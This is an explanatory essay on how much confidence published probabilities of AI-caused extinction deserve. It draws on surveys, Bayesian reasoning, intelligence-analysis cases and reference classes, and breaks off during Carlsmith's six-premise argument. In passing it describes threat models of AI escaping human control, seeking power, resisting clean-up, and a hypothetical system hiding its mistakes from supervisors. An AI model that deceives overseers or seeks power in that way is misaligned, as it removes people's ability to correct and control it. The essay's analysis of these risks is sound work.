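# How much confidence forecasts of existential risk from AI deserve: their evidence and the disagreement among experts

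## What forecasts of AI extinction say, and why a probability is not enough

An existential risk forecast for AI is an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Researchers often informally call this probability p(doom). Most of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Someone might use such a system to make weapons capable of harm on an enormous scale, or its makers might lose control of it.

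Published estimates range from 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

### Who makes the forecasts, and who uses them

Surveys of AI researchers supply some of the most quoted figures. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked roughly half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The respondents know the technology well but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, are not known to be unusually good at forecasting.

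Safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under human control, tend to give higher figures. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the statement in full. A month later another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

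Forecasts also come from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions a few months or years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts from both superforecasters and domain experts, whom it picks for their knowledge of the subject. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the two groups spent months trying to change each other's minds. Since 2025, it has also surveyed both groups repeatedly in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

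Politicians and campaigners cite forecasts of AI extinction as reasons to act. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, Keir Starmer's former chief secretary, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter asking Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a new international treaty on AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders gave the Anthropic warnings as the reason for a bill to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. By December Sanders was telling the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

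It therefore matters a lot whether the figures are credible. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think they are not, at least as a basis for public policy, as they argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But they grant that a reliable estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the problem a top priority for society.

### Outcomes that people confuse

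Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future. For example, an AI system that nobody can switch off might run the world, or a totalitarian regime might use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Grey and Segerie count all of these outcomes as existential because humanity could never recover its full potential.

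A catastrophe is less severe than extinction because humanity could still rebuild afterward. Many surveys define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 would not have met that threshold, since it killed 50 to 100 million people out of a little under two billion.

The catastrophe figure is an upper limit on the probability of sudden extinction, since killing everybody involves killing 10% of everybody. It is not an upper limit on existential risk as a whole, which includes disempowerment, because disempowerment could happen with hardly any deaths. A forecaster who fears a quiet loss of control more than mass killing could consistently give 3% for catastrophe and 20% for existential risk.

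"Catastrophic" can also cover outcomes less severe than extinction. The University of Queensland (2026) reported expert estimates of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a purely financial disaster would count. Everyday language is even vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean almost any outcome discussed in this section.

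### Horizon and condition

A figure also needs a time horizon, and often a condition. The LEAP survey of May and June 2026 shows how much these matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead within five years) by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the figure is 2%. If progress is rapid but the horizon is 2030, it is 1%. For a much smaller disaster, which kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the same panel's median is 62% by 2050.

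Conditions matter for another reason. Suppose that two people both accept 10% for a rapid world and 2% for a slow one, and that for simplicity those are the only two possibilities. One of them thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. Weighting the two figures gives

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

The other thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance, so the same calculation gives 8.4%. The two agree completely about how dangerous advanced AI is and disagree about how soon it will arrive, but anyone who saw only their totals would think they disagreed about the danger.

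Much of the public debate leaves these details out. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, collects individual estimates in its *List of p(doom) values* and warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Its entry for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is for extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated. Grey and Segerie list Hinton at 10–20% without the time horizon or the condition about regulation. Hubinger's statement is better than most here because it gives both an outcome (all humans dead) and a time horizon (ten years), while Irving's gives the outcome but no date.

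### Subjective probability and Bayes' rule

Forecasters have no past cases of superintelligence to count, as insurers count car accidents. A forecast of existential risk from AI is therefore largely a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a particular person believes that something will happen. People usually interpret such a number in terms of betting. Someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but the bet works well enough as a thought experiment.

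The rules of probability require a person's estimates to be consistent with each other. Anyone who gives 10% for extinction by 2100 must give 90% for no extinction by then, and cannot give 15% for extinction by 2050. But the rules don't determine what the probability of extinction should be, so one person can give 0.1% and another 90% without either breaking them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for the evidence. Hinton seems to view such numbers similarly, including the 10–20% estimate. He told CNN that anyone who gives these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark repeated in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The usual defence is that nothing better is available, which can be true even if the criticism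 is correct. Grace and colleagues, for example, concede that their respondents' forecasts are unreliable but reply that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on".

Evidence comes in through Bayes' rule, the standard arithmetic for changing one's mind. It starts from a prior, the probability a person assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not: a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In that form it reads

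odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, testers find that a new AI system hides its mistakes from its supervisors. A worried forecaster and a sceptic agree that this finding is three times as likely if AI is heading for an existential disaster as it is if AI is not. The worried forecaster's prior for disaster is 5%, so the finding raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. The sceptic's prior is 0.1%, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%.

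Both have responded correctly, but the worried forecaster's odds are still about 53 times the sceptic's. Three independent findings of that strength would take the worried forecaster past even odds, while the sceptic would need seven. Real forecasters will usually be harder to reconcile, because they will disagree about the likelihood ratio too. Different priors soon stop mattering when strong evidence is plentiful, but when it is scarce, an estimate mostly reflects what the person believed at the outset. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI extinction mostly reflect such prior beliefs.

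### Two ways to arrive at 50%

Suppose someone has tossed a coin a thousand times and got 500 heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. Now suppose a small town is about to choose between two candidates for mayor. Nobody has run a poll, and a visitor knows nothing about either candidate. If asked for the chance that the candidate listed first will win, the visitor might also say 50%.

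Even odds are fair in both cases for a single bet placed now, but new evidence can affect the two figures very differently. If the coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the record becomes 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%, and no sensible person changes their bets. But one decent poll could overturn the visitor's estimate. If a lead of the size it shows is four times as likely for an eventual winner as for an eventual loser, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

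Other people's opinions also count differently in the two cases. If a friend gives 70% for heads on that coin, the visitor can use the record of tosses to show that the friend is mistaken. The visitor has no grounds for calling a friend's 70% for the candidate wrong, because the friend may have heard something or may just have a different hunch.

The probability estimate is the same in the two cases, but the confidence it deserves is different. Confidence here means how sound a basis someone has for the estimate. In everyday English, "I'm confident there will be a disaster" usually just means that the speaker gives disaster a high probability. An estimate can have a poor basis whether it is high or low, so LeCun's figure of under 0.01% needs support as much as Yampolskiy's 99.9% does.

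Axios observed that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". People outside hear it as a safety rating, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about how much risk the public will accept, but it misleads about the numbers, because aircraft engineers have test flights and failure records to work from, while Hubinger has no record of earlier superintelligences. Without such a record, the danger could as easily be larger than 10% as smaller.

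Irving's 50% might be like the coin or like the mayor's election, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. So it matters how much confidence all these forecasts deserve, as well as how large the risk is. That depends on how much evidence supports them, how far apart informed people could reasonably be, and how much the numbers would change if somebody learned more.

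## Three things that confidence in a forecast can mean

In 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its work on weapons of mass destruction. They were wrong, and it was also unclear what they meant by "high confidence". It could have meant that the judgement was 90% likely to be true, or that it was only about 60% likely but most analysts agreed with it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that there was little discussion inside or outside government of which meaning was intended.

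The agencies' later guidelines still base confidence on several factors, including the number of sources, the quality of the information and the risk of deception. These seem hard to combine on a single scale. Friedman, a political scientist, and Zeckhauser, an economist, propose three separate attributes instead.

The evidential basis of an estimate is how much it rests on evidence about the case rather than on the forecaster's starting assumptions. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this "reliability of available evidence". The range of reasonable opinion is the spread of estimates that informed people could defend on the same evidence. Responsiveness is how much the estimate is likely to change if the forecaster gathers more information in the time available. An estimate deserves more confidence if its evidential basis is strong, the range is narrow and responsiveness is low.

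### Measuring the attributes

Friedman and Zeckhauser quantify all three with second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which probability estimate to give. A forecaster asked about extinction might think 1% is the most defensible answer on present evidence, 5% is slightly less defensible, and 40% is hard to defend but not absurd. Rating every figure from 0% to 100% in this way produces a curve that shows how credible the forecaster finds each one.

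Statisticians often use a family of curves called beta distributions for this. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ (a + b), and they update it by adding one to a for each comparable case in which the event happened and one to b for each in which it did not.

Suppose one forecaster starts from a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%. Another starts from Beta(1, 1), a flat prior that gives every probability equal credibility and has a mean of 50%. Both then look at the same record of comparable cases.

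| Cases seen | Times the event happened | Estimate from Beta(1, 19) | Estimate from flat prior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45 points |
| 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0.1 points |

The first forecaster's answer is 5% throughout, but it is pure assumption with no cases and close to what anyone with an open mind would say after 1,000. In a footnote, Friedman and Zeckhauser define a measure of this improvement in the evidential basis: the gap between the analyst's present curve and the curve the same analyst would have had after starting from a flat prior, which shrinks as the basis improves.

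The definition wrongly gives a perfect score to the 50% forecast of the visitor who knew nothing about the town's mayoral election. The visitor started from a flat prior and had no data, so the gap is zero. A flat prior also depends on how someone divides the possibilities. It gives extinction 50% if the options are extinction and no extinction, but 33% if they are extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither. It is safer to try several priors and see whether they all lead to about the same answer.

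The width of the curve corresponds to the range of reasonable opinion as one person perceives it. For Beta(1, 19), 95% of the credibility lies between about 0.1% and 18%. After the 1,000 cases, it lies between about 4% and 6%. But a forecaster who has seen no cases could start from Beta(50, 950), which is just as narrow around 5%, and a rival could start from Beta(950, 50) and be equally sure of 95%. In a dispute like the one over AI, the distance between informed people's estimates is therefore a better measure of that range than the width of any one person's curve.

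Responsiveness is second-order uncertainty about what a forecaster's estimate will be later. A forecaster with a Beta(1, 19) prior and no data starts at 5%, and moves to 9.5% if the event happens in the next case or to 4.8% if it doesn't. A forecaster who has already seen 1,000 cases would hardly move after one more. But if no new case will turn up before a decision is due, neither estimate will change. Responsiveness therefore depends on what people can find out in time as well as on what they already know.

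### How the attributes come apart

In this example, the estimate gets better evidence, a narrower range and more stability. These changes often happen together, but they don't have to.

Forecasters can have good evidence and agree closely, whatever the probability of the event. A card drawn from a well-shuffled deck has a one-in-two chance of being black and a one-in-thirteen chance of being an ace, and nobody who understands cards disputes either figure.

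Climate science combines good evidence with a wider range of opinion. Scientists estimate the probability of a given amount of warming from detailed simulations, which leave fairly little room for their prior assumptions. But those who use different models or data sets often reach substantially different answers.

People can also agree closely when the evidence is poor. A doctor who has run no tests can tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely because it is rare, and any colleague would say the same. The doctor may have excellent records of other patients but knows nothing specific about this one. Forecasters who share a prior because they all trust the same few experts could agree just as closely without any such records.

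Friedman and Zeckhauser use the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 as an example of a question with poor evidence and a wide range of opinion. Any answer is largely speculation, and reasonable people will differ a lot. Yet further study is unlikely to change anyone's mind soon, so by the standard of responsiveness these estimates deserve high confidence. That kind of confidence is useful for deciding whether to wait for more research, but it is no reason to think the estimates are accurate.

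### The climate panel's grid and the weight of evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, bases its confidence ratings on evidence and agreement. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a nine-cell grid that grades evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises as both improve, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, lead authors are to report those two grades and assign no level of confidence.

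The guidance says that confidence is not a probability. It forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. They should give a probability for an outcome only when their confidence is high or very high. Under these rules, a chapter on human extinction from AI would probably contain no probabilities.

Evidence and agreement roughly match the first two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's attributes, though how much people actually agree is not quite the same as the range of opinions they could defend. The grid has no counterpart to the third attribute, responsiveness. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts.

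Philosophers have drawn a related distinction for a century. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to what he called the "weight of argument". The philosopher James Joyce later contrasted the weight of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, with its balance, meaning how strongly it favours one answer. The thousand coin tosses and the unpolled election have the same balance, since neither favours one side, but very different weights. Lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance, as Peden (2018) points out, which can cause confusion.

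Weight is close to evidential basis, but a large amount of evidence isn't necessarily good evidence. A hundred vague rumours might barely change anyone's prior, while one credible eyewitness can be enough to convict. Joyce also connected weight with stability, arguing that one more piece of evidence should move a well-supported probability less. Responsiveness adds the practical question of whether more evidence is coming.

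### Abbottabad and al-Kibar

In spring 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects published accounts of the estimates Obama heard of the chance that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, most people said about 80%, and some went as low as 30% or 40%.

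They had all seen the same intelligence. Morell had lived through the Iraq mistake and distrusted circumstantial evidence, whereas the counterterrorism officials had had a run of recent successes. A "Red Team" told to be sceptical gave the lowest estimate. Much of the spread therefore came from people's priors and instructions. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he settled on fifty-fifty, but Kay rejects that reading of his words in *The Point Of Probabilities*.

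The evidence was circumstantial and opinions varied widely, and neither had changed much since the previous autumn, when Obama first heard about the compound and asked for more intelligence. By spring the agencies had run out of workable ways to get any, and the longer Obama waited, the likelier it was that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. In their 2018 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness to new information was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed over those months, and that this change was decisive. Bin Laden was there, but one success cannot show whether 60% or 95% had been the better estimate.

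The earlier article also shows how analysts could have quantified responsiveness. In one imagined briefing, the chance that bin Laden is there is 70%, and after another month's work the estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. On average, it will move by about 7 percentage points. In a second briefing, the chance is also 70%, but the month's work has a 35% chance of proving that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of revealing nothing. The average movement is then 21 points, so waiting is much more attractive.

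In both briefings the average of the possible later estimates is still 70%. For the second it is

0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.5 × 70% = 70%.

Analysts who expect new evidence to raise their estimate to 80% should already be saying 80%. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% but fully expects the next year's evidence to be alarming should give a higher figure now.

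In spring 2007 US intelligence acquired photographs from inside a building at Al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, and analysts matched its windows, doors and ducts to overhead images. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials said they had told President George W. Bush that they had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor, medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build it, and low confidence that it was for a weapons programme.

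They still believed all of these claims. One official explained that the low rating reflected a smaller body of evidence and did not mean "more or less sure." The agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no work on designing a weapon, but they couldn't think of any other use for the reactor. The range of opinion on the weapons claim was therefore narrow, at least among the analysts, even though the evidence for it was weak.

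The government also used red teams here. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, recalled that nobody could find an explanation other than a reactor. NTI, a group that works on nuclear security, records that some outsiders were sceptical at first, including Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the photographs were not yet public. The range of reasonable opinion covers only people who have the same evidence, so ElBaradei's doubts at that stage don't show that the range was wide.

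Bush decided not to bomb the site because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was hard to demonstrate when confidence in a weapons programme was low. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that waiting carried little risk, since analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material. They seem to understate the risk, because the officials at the briefing said the reactor was only "weeks and possibly months" from starting operations, and bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Israel, which had discussed the options with Washington, destroyed the building that September.

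The ratings were also partly connected to the decision. According to an account on Arms Control Wonk (2011), Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, later told others that he had kept to the facts but shaped his presentation to discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak.

### Whether people use the distinctions

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two experiments to test whether the three attributes mean anything to people who haven't studied them. In the first, 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington, mostly American military officers and civilian officials, each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a possible terrorist plot. Friedman and Zeckhauser randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points (for example, a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound). They also varied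 whether the analysts had a little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the decision on a seven-point scale. The supporting information to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* gives the average effects:

| Change in the description | Support for acting | Support for gathering more information |
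|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 |
| More reliable evidence | +0.25 | −0.28 |
| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 |
| Less responsiveness | +0.27 | −0.59 |

The professionals paid attention to all three attributes, though the probability had the largest effect on whether they supported acting. The effect of better evidence on that support just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the effect of responsiveness is no longer significant under a different statistical method (p = 0.09). The results on gathering more information are firmer, and responsiveness matters most there, as the researchers had predicted.

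They had not predicted that disagreement would matter so much for delay, so they looked at the two attributes together. These are the average ratings for gathering more information first:

| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants were clearly more willing to act only when the analysts agreed and further work was also unlikely to change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that people first consider whether waiting would bring new information and, if it wouldn't, still hesitate when experts disagree. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. Participants may also have assumed that analysts who disagreed could resolve their differences with more time, even when told that further work was unlikely to change the estimate.

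In the second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten forecasts about politics and world affairs, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. After each forecast, they rated on a five-point scale how well they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether studying the subject further could change their own answer. (The article dates the survey to June 2017, presumably by mistake, since in the questions the end of 2016 is still in the future.)

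They gave all three attributes the same score only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the scores differed by at least three points. These differences varied with the subject of the question, so they were not just noise. For Clinton's chances, people tended to report unusually good evidence and an unusually stable estimate, but also an unusually wide range of opinion. The correlation between evidence and range of opinion was only 0.27, while the correlation between range of opinion and responsiveness was 0.53. The second may be higher partly because an amateur who studies a subject further mostly learns what other people already know.

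Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision, and that the effects would not be the same size in one. The survey also presented all three attributes to the professionals in a single sentence, whereas the researchers know of no real case in which national security officials discussed all three together. The experiments tested whether people notice the distinctions, not whether noticing them improves decisions or whether people's confidence ratings are accurate. Asking forecasters of AI extinction to rate their own confidence would therefore probably produce meaningful answers, though the ratings might not be accurate.

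### Whether three attributes are enough

Friedman and Zeckhauser defend their list on the grounds that it follows the steps of Bayesian reasoning: how much the prior still matters, what the forecaster thinks now, and how further evidence might change that view. They don't say the list is complete. In 2013 they argued that analysts should express confidence as responsiveness, and that the amount of information behind an estimate should have little influence on the decision. They later gave the other two attributes a role, mainly for ethical and political reasons, since many people oppose governments doing harm without solid proof or over experts' objections.

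A forecaster's past accuracy fits fairly well into the existing scheme, though it could be a fourth attribute. Someone who learns that a forecaster has usually been right can treat that as evidence that the forecaster's estimate is more credible.

Possibilities that nobody has thought of are harder to account for. Second-order uncertainty spreads credibility over a set of answers, and to work out each answer, the forecaster has to decide which ways the event could happen. In their earlier article, Friedman and Zeckhauser leave aside what they call ignorance, where nobody can define all the possible answers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate a similar problem, structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works or from competing ways of thinking about it.

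An estimate can do well on all three attributes and still be far too low if the real danger is one that no forecaster has imagined. Suppose that every forecaster has considered only two dangers, an AI system that escapes its makers' control and a terrorist who uses such a system to design a virus. They could have plenty of evidence about both, agree closely and expect no surprises.

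## Whether past events or step-by-step arguments can support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI extinction rest on almost no evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the premise that anyone who wants a government to act on a probability must be able to justify it to a sceptic. They know of only three ways to do that. A forecaster can reason inductively, from how often similar things have happened, or deductively, from a theory of how the thing works. Failing that, they can offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust it.

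In their view, induction fails because nothing like the arrival of superintelligence has happened before. Deduction fails because nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and its governance will develop. Personal judgement can't fill the gap, because a forecaster's intuitions also have to come from past cases or from some idea of how the world works. (A good record on other questions might earn a forecaster some trust, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that too.)

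They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept that better evidence about AI could turn up. So their argument depends on whether anyone can find suitable past cases or an adequate theory.

### How to forecast an asteroid impact

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Every event belongs to many such sets. An insurer can compare a young driver with other people in the same city, other young drivers, or owners of the same car, and will get a somewhat different accident rate each time. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the rates might differ by 20%, a difference small enough for an insurance company to accept.

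Comparable past events are harder to choose for political forecasts. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested that an exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each category might give a very different rate, and the historical record doesn't settle which one to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

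Asteroids show how someone can get around it for a disaster that nobody has ever witnessed. Instruments have recorded thousands of small impacts. The more energy an impact releases, the rarer it is, and the rate falls in a regular way. In round numbers chosen for illustration, suppose that about four impacts a year release at least as much energy as a thousand tonnes of TNT, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer. An impact a hundred million times as powerful is eight tenfold increases away, so its expected rate is

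4 ÷ 8⁸ ≈ 0.00000024 a year,

or about once in four million years. Researchers also need to know how powerful an impact has to be to threaten civilisation. They can work that out from data on nuclear weapons tests and some physics, which together show how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The answer depends heavily on the size of the asteroid. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, quote an expert estimate for large impacts of about one in a billion a year.

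The method works because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one. It quickly becomes unreliable when applied to human affairs. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* applies a similar method to famines and other disasters of past centuries. Their frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people they kill, so those that kill 10% come about once in 500 years. Extending that trend to 100% would imply human extinction every 5,000 years. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the trend evidently stops holding somewhere before 100%, and we have no physical law from which to work out where.

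With AI, even the starting data are missing. A pebble is a small version of an asteroid, but a chatbot that gives someone a wrong refund is not a small version of a system that takes over the world. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that asteroid estimates describe what would happen if nobody intervened. AI has no baseline of this kind because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a good product.

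### Species, inventions and faulty products

Narayanan and Kapoor mention three reference classes that people have proposed for AI: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that cause mass deaths. They dismiss all of them in a sentence. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, took such comparisons more seriously and tried to get numbers out of them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that surpasses humans.)

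The study won a second prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. Freitas-Groff calls it "a rough, non-academic exercise". These are its main results for extinction over fifty years:

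| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable one appears | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Incidents with current AI, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

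Freitas-Groff gives the species comparison the most weight, partly because many people already worry that AI could do to us what we have done to other animals. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the base rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of none that has driven another species to extinction. Counting all eight species of great ape lowers the rate to 6%, and counting the 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. The same evidence therefore gives rates that differ 450-fold, depending on which species count as intelligent.

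It is also unclear whether any of these animals resemble us. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people design and train AI systems. The second difference seems important, but it helps only if we know how to use the control we have.

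For inventions, Freitas-Groff counts technologies that might have seemed likely to wipe people out and didn't, then updates a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior using the method described earlier. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). A list of seven inventions gives 6.25% and a list of 81 gives 0.61%, which are close to the two ends of the range in the table. A flat prior would roughly double both figures, to 11% and 1.2%. The result therefore depends on which inventions someone counts as threatening and on the prior, which the evidence can't correct because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

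Product defects, which include car recalls and withdrawn drugs, are the closest thing in the study to industrial accidents. The data are plentiful, but they measure how often products turn out to be faulty, and those faults are far less severe than human extinction. Real industrial disasters are closer in severity, but they lack the feature that worries Carlsmith most. Radioactive material from a damaged reactor is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to prevent the clean-up, as an AI system with its own objectives might.

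Depending on how Freitas-Groff combines and interprets all these classes, the prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average also depends on the type of mean. The ordinary weighted mean is 3.75%, but the geometric mean, which a few tiny values can pull down sharply, is 0.03%.

These figures are for extinction only. Freitas-Groff separately estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans. Existential risk should lie between the two sets of figures, since it includes permanent disempowerment but not cases where AI controls resources on people's behalf.

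Critics often complain that this kind of exercise turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff reasonably replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it's useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% is probably thinking about mammoths, rather than the asteroids behind an estimate of 0.01%. But then the number mostly reflects a view about what AI resembles, and we can't tell from past cases which view is correct.

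The fate of the large animals is at least some evidence that a more capable species can be very dangerous to others, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they write that we can learn nothing from these classes about losing control of AI. They are right that this evidence doesn't produce a usable probability.

They also concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) builds on the same thought by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and risk managers often have to work with contested probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgements. Both points are true, but unlike AI forecasters, the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights.

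### Carlsmith's six premises

Deduction can give an exact probability when a theory covers everything that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is smashing busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of them, so the only uncertainty left is which bust holds it.

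Researchers have tried to calculate when AI might match people by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain, then estimating how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates. Even if the assumptions were sound, they would help predict only when AI might match people, not whether people would lose control of it.

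Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided one route to disaster into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
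|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
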